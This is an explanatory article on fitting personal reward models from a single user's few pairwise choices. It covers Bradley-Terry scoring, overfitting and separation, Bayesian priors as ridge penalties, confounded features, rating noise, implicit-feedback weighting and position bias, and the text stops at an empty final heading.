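# Learning a reward model from one person's sparse feedback: statistical pitfalls and remedies

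## What is a personal reward model, and how is it learned?

A reward model scores an AI system's responses to a prompt, giving higher scores to those that people are likely to prefer. Developers use the scores to train language models and to choose between candidate answers. Most reward models are shared, meaning that the developer fits one model to everyone's feedback and a response gets the same score for every person. A personal reward model makes the score depend on which person the system is serving. Developers want such models because people disagree about what a good answer is, but they are hard to learn because each person provides very little evidence of what they like.

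That evidence usually comes as choices between two answers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced a website where visitors type a question, receive answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Suppose a visitor named Ana asks how to descale a kettle. Answer A is three sentences long, and answer B is a page long, with headings and a safety notice. Ana picks A. Over the next month she makes nineteen more choices, about recipes, a tax form and a letter to her landlord. The task of a personal reward model is to use these twenty comparisons to predict her next choice.

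### From choices to scores

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Bradley and Terry, published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the short kettle answer scores 1.2 and the long one 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted chance that Ana picks the short one is 0.69. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

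The formula uses only the difference between two scores. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two answers to one prompt score 101 and 100, while two answers to another prompt score 1 and 0. Both pairs differ by 1, so in each pair the higher-scoring answer has a predicted probability of 0.73 of being chosen. Comparisons determine the order of answers to the same prompt but not the overall level of their scores, so the losing answer that scored 100 is not necessarily better than the winning answer that scored 1.

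Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built a well-known shared reward model on this formula in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They hired labellers to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. They added a final layer that outputs a single number to a language model, then trained it so that the preferred summary would tend to get the higher number. The labellers agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons, and a shared model can represent their disagreements only as chance. Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that the usual procedure treats real differences between people as noise around a ranking on which everyone agrees.

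A personal reward model adds a variable u for the person, so r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, u). *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two direct ways to do this. A developer can train a separate reward model for each person on that person's comparisons alone, or train a single model that takes an identifier for the person as input along with the prompt.

A simple version of the separate model describes each response by a list of features φ(x, y), such as its length or warmth, and learns how much weight Ana gives each one. Her reward for a response is the weighted sum of its features. In practice, the features are rarely so easy to name. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that developers usually take them from the internal activations of a language model, which for several common models means 4,096 numbers per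 response. The weights can then be estimated with ordinary logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to the feature differences between the two answers in each pair.

### Maximum likelihood and overfitting

The usual way to find the weights is maximum likelihood. For any candidate weights, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each choice Ana made. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and the maximum likelihood weights are the ones that make it largest.

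In the simplest case, every pair offers Ana a short answer and a long one, and a single weight w is the extra reward she gets from the short one. If she picks the short answer in seven of ten pairs, the likelihood is σ(w)^7 × (1 − σ(w))^3. This is highest when σ(w) = 0.7, so w is about 0.85.

Now suppose Ana picks the short answer all ten times. The likelihood keeps rising as w grows, so no finite value maximizes it. Aiyer and Shao run into the same problem when one chatbot wins every repeated comparison in a set, and by convention they record the estimate as infinite. An infinite weight would mean that Ana will never choose a long answer again. Ten choices are too few to support that, because someone who picks the short answer only 80% of the time will still pick it ten times in a row about one time in nine.

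This is overfitting. The model treats a chance pattern in the sample as a lasting feature of the person, so it fits the old choices better than it predicts new ones. This example estimated one weight from ten choices. A model with 4,096 weights and twenty choices can fit far more chance patterns.

### Prior and posterior

Bayesian statistics can moderate such estimates. Before seeing any of Ana's feedback, the analyst chooses a prior, a probability distribution over the possible weights. The analyst then multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. This gives the posterior, the distribution over her weights given her choices.

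In the one-weight example, let the prior be a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Under this prior, a taste for short answers is as likely as a taste for long ones, and a very strong taste in either direction is unlikely. The table compares the maximum-likelihood weight with the most probable weight under the posterior.

| Ana's choices so far | Predicted chance of a short choice next, maximum likelihood | The same, with the prior |
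|---|---|---|
| None | No estimate | 0.50 |
| 7 short out of 10 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 10 short out of 10 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 70 short out of 100 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The prior changes the prediction a good deal after ten choices but hardly at all after a hundred, because by then the likelihood is so sharply peaked that it dominates the product of the two.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, apply this reasoning to language models. They represent a user's taste as weights, summing to one, over 16 to 29 scoring criteria, depending on the task. Their prior gives each criterion the same expected weight, and after feedback they use the posterior mean as their estimate. They drew several samples of feedback from the same simulated users on three tasks: summarising radiology reports, captioning images and writing stories. With 100 comparisons or fewer, the posterior means varied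 less from sample to sample than the maximum-likelihood estimates did. However, the simulated users often preferred text from models built with the maximum-likelihood weights.

Unlike a single best estimate, a posterior also shows how uncertain the estimate is. In simulations where their assumptions held exactly, Shen and colleagues found that intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after only ten comparisons. They also note that the remaining uncertainty does not depend only on the number of comparisons. If none of the pairs Ana saw differed in warmth, her choices give no direct information about whether she likes warmth, however many she made.

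All of this depends on the choice of prior. An even mixture is convenient but may not describe any actual person. A hierarchical model instead learns the prior from other people's choices.

### What the reward is for

A reward model steers a language model, called the policy in this literature, but does not write text itself. There are three main ways to connect the two.

Developers can fine-tune the policy, that is, adjust its parameters so that it produces responses with higher rewards. Stiennon and colleagues did so by reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, with the objective

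R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, and π₀(y|x) is its probability before this training. The subtracted term grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, which keeps the output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and β sets the strength of this penalty. A developer does this training once for a shared reward, but personal rewards would require a separate training run and set of parameters for every user. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) consider this computationally infeasible at scale.

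Some researchers aim to personalize a model with less training. Shen and colleagues train one specialist model per criterion, then average the specialists' parameters using a person's estimated weights for the criteria, with no further training for that person. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a single policy for everyone and place a short learned code for each person in front of the prompt. They train the policy and the codes directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

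Best-of-N sampling does not train the policy. The system generates N candidate answers, scores each with the reward model and shows the person the highest-scoring one. Stiennon and colleagues tried values of N from 8 to 512. Generating N answers to deliver one takes time, and Rezk and colleagues judge the delay too long for personalised text generation.

The method that Rezk and colleagues put to the test is reward-guided decoding, which applies the reward while the answer is still being written. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the system takes the policy's most probable next tokens and picks the token v with the highest value of

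log π(v | x, text so far) + λ r(v | x, text so far, u)

The number λ sets the weight of the personal reward, which is multiplied by λ and added to the log-probability of each candidate token. Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3, and their rewards are 0.1 and 0.9. With λ at 0, the first token scores higher. With λ at 1, the totals are about −0.59 and −0.30, so the second scores higher. This method requires the reward model to score unfinished answers, although it was trained on comparisons between finished ones.

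A system can also personalise without a reward model. In-context learning puts examples of a person's past choices or writing into the prompt and relies on the language model to pick up the pattern. Commercial practice is closer to this approach. According to Kirk and colleagues, deployed systems typically insert information about the user into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation.

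### How much data one person provides

Large preference datasets are large because many people contributed to them. Aiyer and Shao note that the January 2024 data from Chatbot Arena contains 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) found that 115 of the 13,383 people in a smaller public release from the same site had at least 25 votes. Xu and colleagues started from such active users, removed ties and set aside a fifth of each person's comparisons for testing, which left only 38 people with 25 comparisons to train on. They treated half of these people as existing users and half as newcomers with a shorter history.

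PRISM was designed with individuals in mind. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations on subjects they chose. Participants rated up to four answers to their opening prompt on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and two more at every later turn. They rated 68,371 responses in total, or about 46 per person. Researchers turn the ratings into comparisons, and a typical participant supplies about 22 in the version Rezk and colleagues use. Dong and colleagues consider PRISM too small for modeling individual participants effectively.

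The TLDR dataset of Reddit summaries is the exception. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) kept only the five labellers with the most comparisons, each of whom had made thousands. Rezk and colleagues trained on data from ten labellers.

| Dataset and group | People | Comparisons per person |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, all voters | 90,000 | fewer than 3 |
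| Chatbot Arena, active voters treated as existing users | 19 | 25 |
| Chatbot Arena, active voters treated as newcomers | 19 | 12 |
| PRISM, training users | 1,232 | 22.1 |
| PRISM, newcomers | 139 | 14.5 |
| Reddit TLDR, ten labellers | 10 | 2,097 |
| Reddit TLDR, five busiest labellers | 5 | 5,373 |

The TLDR labellers are a poor stand-in for Ana because they were paid workers whom the researchers had trained to apply a common standard, which made their choices similar. Dong and colleagues calculate that the majority vote of the five busiest labellers matches each one's own choices 81 to 87% of the time. The dataset with the most evidence about each person therefore contains rather little personal taste.

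Many researchers make up for the shortage of data by simulating people. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, create each simulated user as a random mixture of ten existing reward models, so they can generate as many comparisons as an experiment needs. They do not claim that these users behave much like humans. Another way to get more data is to count more kinds of behaviour as feedback. The reward models in *UXBench Pro* (2026) learn from likes, dislikes and requests to regenerate an answer, as well as from choices between two answers.

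Researchers in recommender systems and in the economics of consumer choice worked on this problem long before it arose for language models. Recommender systems predict which films or products a customer will like from a handful of that customer's ratings and the ratings of everyone else. Economists use random utility models, in which a buyer picks the option with the highest total of its value to them and a random term. The Bradley-Terry model is one of these. Park and colleagues cite economic work going back to the early 1990s on estimating such models when buyers differ. Methods from both fields carry over to language models, but Zollo and colleagues stress that a prompt has too many possible responses for any system to explore through one person's reactions, whereas a shop has a fixed catalogue.

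## Why does a model fitted to one person's few choices overfit?

A reward model with many weights can match every one of a person's few choices, including the careless ones. It could also match choices made by flipping a coin, so a perfect match is weak evidence that the model has learned the person's taste.

### Fitting a coin

Suppose Ana's reward is a weighted sum of d features, with weights w. For each of her n comparisons, let z be the features of answer A minus those of answer B. The model predicts that she chooses A when w·z is positive and B when it is negative. If coin tosses replaced her choices, the data would contain no information about her taste, but some weights might still reproduce all n tosses.

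The information theorist Thomas Cover published the exact odds in 1965. Of the 2^n possible patterns of answers, the number that some weights can reproduce is

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

where (n−1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n−1. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one comparison at a time. Take any pattern that some weights reproduce on the first n pairs. Those weights also predict an answer for the new pair, so at least one way of extending the pattern works. Both ways work only if some weights that fit the old answers score the new pair as an exact tie, because a tiny nudge then tips the prediction in either direction. Insisting on a tie uses up one degree of freedom, so C(n, d−1) patterns have this property. Hence C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and repeating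 the step gives the formula.

With fifteen comparisons and ten features, the probability that some set of weights matches answers chosen by coin flips is 14,913/16,384, or about 0.91. When the number of comparisons, n, is no larger than the number of features, d, some set of weights always matches them, because this requires solving n independent linear equations in at least n unknowns. When n = 2d, the probability is one half. The table gives the probabilities for twenty comparisons, the number Ana made.

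| Features | Chance that some weights reproduce 20 coin tosses |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.82 |
| 15 | 0.99 |
| 20 or more | 1 |

A reward model that reads 4,096 activations is far beyond the last row. It can score 100% on Ana's twenty choices whatever they were.

The count assumes that the difference vectors z are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Continuous measurements such as activations usually meet this condition, but binary features often break it because the same difference vector recurs. The weights can then fit fewer patterns of answers. For example, if Ana sees the same pair twice and changes her mind, no weights can reproduce both answers.

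Perfect fits are more common with people's choices than with coin flips because people are more predictable. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved this for normally distributed features when both features and observations are numerous. For coin flips, the threshold for a perfect fit is one feature for every two observations, and it falls as outcomes become more predictable. One set of their simulations used 4,000 observations and features that had no effect on the outcome. When one outcome occurred 90% of the time, every simulated dataset allowed a perfect fit once the number of features exceeded 28% of the number of observations. Similarly, if a person picks the shorter answer nine times in ten and is indifferent to everything else, about one feature for every four choices is enough for a perfect fit.

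Different weights can also reproduce all the old answers yet predict opposite outcomes for a new case. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calls such a case ambiguous. By the tie argument, a new case is ambiguous for a fraction C(n, d−1)/C(n, d) of the answer patterns that the weights can fit. For fifteen comparisons and ten features, that fraction is 0.87. Cover's calculation treats all those patterns as equally likely and ignores any tendency of similar cases to get similar answers. Real choices have some of that regularity, which makes it possible to learn from them.

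### Weights without a limit

Ana chose the short answer all ten times, so no finite weight maximizes the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The same happens with any number of features whenever some weights reproduce every choice. Suppose the weights w fit three choices, and the chosen answers' rewards exceed those of the rejected answers by 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The likelihood is σ(0.2) × σ(0.5) × σ(1), or 0.25. Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies these margins by ten and raises the likelihood to 0.87, and multiplying the original weights by a hundred raises it above 0.999999. Scaling the weights up further always increases the likelihood and pushes the predicted probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

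Statisticians call this separation, and it can affect a single part of a model. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to 262 basketball games from the start of the 2014–15 NBA season, when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all seventeen of their games. Standard software estimated the team's strength at −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97, and gave no warning. The maximum likelihood estimate is actually minus infinity, and its standard error is infinite. The printed numbers only show where the algorithm stopped. Anyone who relied on them would find no evidence that the 76ers were weaker than the Spurs, who had won thirteen of seventeen games.

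Collecting more choices does not always remove separation. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyse data in which the answer with the higher true reward always wins. Even with unlimited data of this kind, a reward model with unbounded scores can keep improving its fit by widening the margins between them. The fitted reward is finite only if some choices are inconsistent or the model is restricted.

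### Strong taste or careful clicking?

Infinite weights amount to assuming that Ana never makes a mistake. The size of the weights depends on her consistency as well as her taste, and her choices may not reveal how much each contributes.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a noisy judgement. The person perceives the difference between two scores with a random error that follows a logistic distribution, and picks the answer that seems better. If τ is the spread of the error, then

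P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / τ)

Doubling both the rewards and τ leaves every probability unchanged. A small estimated weight on brevity could therefore mean that Ana cares little about length, or that she cares a lot but clicks carelessly. If τ is the same for every comparison, collecting more of her choices won't show which explanation is right. Developers avoid the problem by setting τ to 1, so the reward they estimate is a ratio of taste to noise.

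A different description of noise makes the two distinguishable in principle. Suppose Ana sometimes clicks at random and otherwise follows her taste. If she picks the short answer in eight of ten similar pairs, one explanation is a weight of 1.39 and no random clicks, since σ(1.39) = 0.80. Another is an overwhelming taste for short answers combined with random clicks 40% of the time, which also gives 0.80. The system could test these explanations by showing her pairs with twice the gap in length, where the first predicts a rate of 0.94 and the second still predicts 0.80. But someone whose true rate is 0.80 would pick the short answer at least nine times in 38% of sets of ten choices, so ten more choices may not be enough to tell the explanations apart.

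The scale doesn't affect best-of-N sampling with a purely personal reward, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which response scores highest. It matters a lot in reward-guided decoding, where an inflated scale lets a few noisy choices outweigh the policy's log-probabilities.

### A prior as a penalty

A Gaussian prior stops the weights from running away. Let each weight have a prior mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. Taking the logarithm of prior times likelihood and dropping constants gives

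Σ log P(Ana's choice) − (1 / 2s²) Σ w²

The first sum runs over her comparisons and the second over the weights. The prior acts as a penalty on the squared weights, an approach statisticians call ridge regression. Šinkovec, Geroldinger and colleagues (2020) write the strength of the penalty as λ in *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation*. Here λ equals 1/s², so a narrower prior gives a stronger penalty.

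The best weights are now finite. With all weights at zero, every choice has probability one half and the expression equals −n log 2. The first sum cannot exceed zero, so any weights whose penalty is greater than n log 2 do worse than weights of zero. For twenty comparisons and s = 1, the best weights therefore lie within 5.3 of zero, however many features there are. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a related Bayesian penalty on a neural reward model and proves that this penalty also rules out a best fit with probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

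The width of the prior largely determines how confident the model becomes under separation, as in the earlier example where Ana picked the short answer ten times out of ten.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Most probable weight | Predicted chance of a short choice next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 2.5 | 2.99 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 5.25 | 0.995 |

A common way to choose the width is to fit part of the data with several penalties and keep the one that best predicts the rest. Šinkovec and colleagues show that this can fail when the data are separated, which is when the penalty matters most. An unpenalised model may then predict the held-out cases perfectly too, in which case the procedure selects a penalty of zero. They regard the damage to prediction as small, but the weights become meaningless. Their alternative criterion estimates the error in the weights and always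 selects some shrinkage.

In *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) base the width of the prior on how large an effect can plausibly be. A change of 5 on the logistic scale moves a probability from 0.01 to 0.50, and they argue that a single input rarely does that much. After putting the inputs on a common scale, they recommend a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 2.5. The Cauchy resembles a bell curve but has heavier tails, so it shrinks small weights while tolerating an occasional large one. It predicted better than Gaussian priors across a collection of datasets. They also warn against deleting features until the software produces a finite answer, a common fix for separation that usually removes the strongest predictors.

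Kosmidis and Firth study a penalty that doesn't require choosing a width. It comes from the Jeffreys prior, which depends only on the observations' features. They prove that the penalty gives finite weights and pulls predictions towards 50:50, but the proof requires at least as many observations as weights. Ana's twenty comparisons would be enough for ten features but not for 4,096.

All these priors are generic, and none contains information about what people tend to like, as a prior learned from other people would.

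### The cost of another feature

Each added feature gives the model another way to fit random variation in Ana's choices as if it were preference, even when the weights stay finite. In a simple case, where the features are uncorrelated, their differences between answers have a variance of 1, and Ana has no strong preferences, the standard large-sample formula gives each estimated weight a variance of 4/n. The predicted score difference for a new pair adds up the errors in all d weights, so its variance is about 4d/n.

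With twenty comparisons, the variance is 0.2 for one feature and 1 for five. In the second case, an error of one standard deviation would make the model assign a probability of 0.73 to Ana choosing one option over another when she is indifferent between them. The formula underestimates the variance for so few comparisons, and it no longer applies at ten features, because half the time no finite estimate exists.

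A penalty lowers this variance but adds bias. Under the same assumptions, the formulas that Šinkovec and colleagues give reduce to

variance of each weight = (n/4) / (n/4 + λ)²

bias of each weight = −λw / (n/4 + λ)

With twenty comparisons, a penalty of λ = 1 cuts the variance of each estimated weight from 0.20 to 0.14 and shrinks the estimate by a sixth on average. A penalty of 5 cuts the variance to 0.05 but halves the estimate on average. Shrinkage adds no bias for features Ana is indifferent to, because their true weights are already zero, but it makes the model underestimate how strongly she feels about the others. The penalty therefore helps if most features are irrelevant to her.

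Larger models raise the same problem. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Adapts to Any* that training separate parameters for each user from scratch inevitably overfits when feedback is sparse. They instead give each person a short list of weights over reward functions that everyone shares. The number of parameters is a poor measure of the risk, though, if something else restricts the fit. Under a squared penalty, the best weights are a combination of the difference vectors Ana has seen, so her 4,096 weights can move away from zero in at most twenty directions. This limits overfitting, but the directions depend on which pairs happened to appear and may have little to do with what she values.

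### Features that move together

Suppose Ana picked the shorter answer in each of her first five comparisons. Each time, the shorter answer also used plainer words and was correct, while the longer one contained a mistake. She may have wanted brevity, plain language or a right answer. If each feature differs by 1 in every pair, the likelihood depends only on the sum of the three weights, so weights of (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 1) fit her choices equally well. Because the features are confounded, five hundred more pairs of the same kind would not show which ones she cares about.

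A penalty selects one set of weights without adding any evidence for it. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the most probable weights are 0.64 for each feature, and the model predicts a 0.87 chance that she will make the same choice in another such pair. Suppose she then chooses between a short answer with a mistake and a longer correct one, both in plain words. The weights on brevity and correctness cancel, so the model gives each answer a 0.50 chance. But if she wanted only correctness, she will nearly always choose the longer answer.

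The split even depends on the units of length. If the developer measures length so that the gap is 2 instead of 1, the same prior attributes two thirds of her preference to brevity. The predicted chance that she picks the short, wrong answer rises from 0.50 to 0.77, though her choices are the same. Putting the features on a common scale, as Šinkovec and colleagues advise for a shared penalty, removes the dependence on units but not the confounding. Only a comparison in which the features favor different answers, such as the short wrong answer against the long right one, provides direct evidence about the split.

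Letting people write their own prompts can prevent such comparisons. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a user's goals affect both the questions they ask and the answers they choose. Someone in a hurry asks quick factual questions and picks short replies. That history contains few requests for careful explanations, so a model trained on it may wrongly predict that the person wants short replies to those too.

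### Shortcuts in large datasets

Pooling feedback from many people averages out chance patterns, but not confounding that comes from how the data were collected. *IsoVRBench* (2026) gives an example from datasets in which people compared clips made by different AI video generators. Some generators won far more often than others, and in one dataset their win rates ranged from 16.8% to 80.9%.

The test used a predictor whose only input was which two generators had made the clips. It chose the generator that had won more often against the other in the rest of the data. In five-fold cross-validation, which predicts each fifth of the comparisons from the other four, its accuracy was 74.1% to 78.2%, depending on the dataset. It beat VideoReward, the trained reward model that did best on average in *IsoVRBench*'s own tests, on every dataset. A reward model can therefore look accurate by recognising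 the generator. A further analysis found that VideoReward does use this shortcut on one benchmark. The same mistake could occur in text comparisons between different language models, since a model's habitual phrasing can identify it.

Evidence from text is harder to interpret. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trained reward models on human-written responses with the ends cut off. A model trained on full responses scored 0.791, compared with 0.805 for the first half and 0.759 for the first quarter. Reward models may be relying on superficial cues in the opening lines, but it may equally be that good answers tend to start well.

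Changing one feature at a time gives a clearer test. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) exaggerates a single feature of a response, for example by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases, while keeping its other meaningful features the same. If the score rises, the reward model is rewarding padding. The paper proposes adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version loses. But if these pairs were added for everyone, Ana's personal reward model would learn that she dislikes the feature, when she may want it.

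A gentler method is to train on ties, which are pairs with no preferred answer. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses the ties that most affect the model's reliance on misleading features. If Ana herself calls a concise answer and its padded version equally good, that is evidence that length alone matters little to her, and training on the tie pulls the model's weight on brevity towards zero.

Personal data can be free of stylistic shortcuts. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a synthetic test of whether reward models can follow individual users' requirements, checked for such shortcuts by comparing the wording of good and bad responses, training classifiers on style alone and paraphrasing the responses. The reward models' preferences stayed the same after paraphrasing, which suggests that they were responding to content. But the good and bad responses in this test were written to resemble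 each other closely, and the pairs Ana sees in ordinary use are not matched this way.

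## What do ratings, clicks and silence reveal about what a person wants?

Ana might choose differently if the system showed her the same two answers again next week. Most of the time she reads an answer, perhaps copies a line, and leaves without making any choice. Researchers in recommender systems have measured how much people contradict their own ratings, and have developed ways to learn from behaviour that users didn't intend as feedback.

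### How consistent are people's ratings?

Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues had people rate the same films more than once, in an experiment that their paper *Rate it again* (2009) built on. The root mean square difference between a person's ratings of the same film, an average that gives large differences extra weight, ranged from 0.557 to 0.816 points across their comparisons.

If the errors on two occasions are independent and equally large, the difference between the ratings has twice the variance of a single error. The typical error in each rating is then 0.39 to 0.58 points. Even predictions based on everyone's exact stable opinions would typically miss their next ratings by that much. Recommender researchers call this limit the magic barrier.

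Noise of this kind can also change which system looks best. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) scored three recommenders against repeated ratings by the same users of the same items. One recommender could rank best or worst, depending on which ratings were used to test it.

Asking a person to rate the same film again can remove some of the noise in their ratings. *Denoising explicit feedback for recommender systems*, a patent application by Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2011), describes a rule for using the second rating. If the two ratings agree, the system keeps that rating. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it deletes the original. Otherwise it keeps the rating nearer the middle of the scale, because a mild rating does less harm if it is wrong. With a threshold of one point, a 5 followed by a 4 becomes a 4, while a 5 followed by a 2 is deleted. People are typically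 less consistent about films they rate near the middle, but asking again about films with extreme ratings improved predictions more. One likely reason is that extreme ratings have more influence on what the system recommends.

The equivalent for Ana would be to show her an old pair again. Each repeat takes the place of a new pair, so repeating makes most sense for the few choices that move her weights the most.

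### The ceiling on accuracy

Repeated comparisons also set a limit on how accurate any model of Ana can be. Suppose she has a stable preference in every pair, and each answer she gives matches it with probability p, independently of her other answers. Her answers on two occasions agree if both match the preference or neither does. If they agree 80% of the time, then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8

and p = (1 + √0.6) / 2, or about 0.89. The best possible model always predicts her stable preference, so it predicts her actual choice 89% of the time. A model that scores higher on a small test set has been lucky.

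The 89% ceiling assumes that she is equally reliable on every pair. If she is instead certain about 60% of pairs and guesses at random on the rest, her answers still agree 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8), but the ceiling falls to 80% because no model can predict random guesses better than chance. All other mixtures fall between these two cases, so 80% agreement means the ceiling is between 80% and 89%.

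The independence assumption can fail too. If Ana remembers her first answer and repeats it, the agreement rate goes up, but her answers are no better a guide to her taste. The same problem complicates a result in *Rating support interfaces to improve user experience and recommender accuracy*, where Nguyen, Kluver and colleagues found that people rated new items more consistently when shown examples of their own earlier ratings. The reminders may have helped people use the scale the same way each time, but they may also have encouraged them to stick to an old opinion.

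Estimating one person's ceiling takes many repeated questions. If Ana answers twenty pairs twice and agrees with herself on sixteen, a rough 95% interval for her agreement rate runs from 62% to 98%, which the formula converts to a ceiling between 75% and 99%. Agreement between different people can't replace her agreement with herself, because it mixes inconsistency with real differences in taste.

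### How much confidence does a click deserve?

Behavioural data is far more plentiful than ratings. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a recommender for a digital television service that used no ratings. It relied on four weeks of viewing records from about 300,000 set-top boxes, covering some 17,000 programmes.

Viewing records contain no clear negative feedback. A viewer who didn't watch a programme may have disliked it, never heard of it or been out that evening. If a model is trained only on the programmes she watched, every observation is positive, and the model can fit them all by predicting that she likes everything.

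Hu and colleagues therefore split each record into two numbers. Let r be the number of times a person watched a programme, with 0.7 meaning 70% of one showing. The preference p is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence in that preference is

c = 1 + αr

where they found that α = 40 worked well. Their model gives every person a vector x and every programme a vector y, predicts the preference as x·y, and minimises

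Σ c (p − x·y)² + a penalty on the squared entries of the vectors

The sum includes every pair of person and programme, even programmes the person never watched, which count as weak evidence of dislike, with a confidence of 1.

The weights can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose Ana would enjoy ten cookery programmes equally, but has heard of only two and watched each of them once. If the model must give all ten the same score, and the penalty is negligible, the best score is the weighted average of the preferences. With equal weights it is 2/10, which suggests that she has little interest in cookery. With the weights above, the two programmes she watched count 41 each and the other eight count 1 each, so the score is 82/90, or 0.91. If she had instead only flicked past one of the ten, with r = 0.05, that programme would have a weight of 3 and the score would be 0.25.

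To test the model, Hu and colleagues ranked all programmes for each person and checked how far down the list the programmes that person watched the following week were. They left out programmes the person had already watched during the training period. A random ranking would place the watched programmes 50% of the way down the list on average, and a lower percentage is better.

| Method | Average position of programmes people went on to watch |
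|---|---|
| Most popular programmes first, same list for everyone | 16.5% |
| Viewing counts taken directly as strength of preference | 13.4% |
| Watched or not, with equal confidence | 10.5% |
| Watched or not, weighted by confidence | 8.6% |

The last three rows use vectors of 100 numbers. The weighted version uses a logarithmic form of the confidence formula because some counts ran into the hundreds. Viewing counts measured preference poorly because they partly depend on the kind of programme. A person may watch a favourite film once and a tolerable series every week.

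Hu and colleagues also had to correct for televisions that stayed on after the viewer had stopped watching. They halved the count for the third programme after a change of channel and reduced the fifth to almost nothing. Their model was still hardly better at predicting what heavy viewers watched than what moderate viewers watched, possibly because several people shared the heavy viewers' televisions. An assistant account that Ana shares with her family would have the same problem.

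A developer can easily add confidence weights to a personal reward model by multiplying the log-probability of each item of feedback by its weight. Forty copied answers at a weight of 0.25 then count as much as ten comparisons at full weight. Without such weights, a few hundred clicks would outweigh Ana's twenty deliberate choices. But the developer has to choose the weights, and Hu and colleagues evaluated theirs by how well the model predicted later viewing. They acknowledge that a recommender is meant to point people to things they would otherwise have missed, not to predict what they will do anyway.

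### What silence is worth

The value of silence as evidence depends on how often the person acts when she is pleased. Suppose Ana copies text from 30% of the answers she likes and 10% of those she doesn't. The model starts from even odds that she likes an answer. If she copies from an answer, Bayes' rule raises the probability that she likes it to 0.75. If she copies nothing, the probability falls to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9), or about 0.44.

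Suppose a user copies 3% of good answers and 1% of bad ones. If an answer has a 0.5 probability of being good, a copy raises that probability to 0.75, but the absence of a copy lowers it only to 0.495. A system that treats every uncopied answer as a failure would learn mostly from events that carry almost no information.

### Position bias

People are more likely to choose an item if it appears where they look first. A common model of clicks on a list multiplies the chance that a person looks at a position by the chance that she wants the item there once she has seen it. If Ana looks at the first result 90% of the time and the third 30% of the time, and has a 50% chance of wanting either once she sees it, she clicks on the first 45% of the time and the third 15% of the time. Judged by raw clicks, the first result looks three times as attractive.

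In comparisons, the equivalent is a habit of favouring one side of the screen. The Bradley-Terry model can include it as a constant b, added when answer A is on the left:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b)

With b = 0.5, Ana picks the left answer 62% of the time when the two are equally good. If the short answer always appears on the left, the model learns this habit as a preference for short answers.

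Developers usually randomise the order of the two answers. This works well over thousands of comparisons, but with only twenty there is a 12% chance that the short answer appears on the same side at least fourteen times. Placing it on each side exactly ten times avoids this. When the system repeats a pair to check Ana's consistency, swapping the answers exposes any habit of clicking on the left. If the order stays the same, that habit makes her look consistent.

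### Feedback that is missing for a reason

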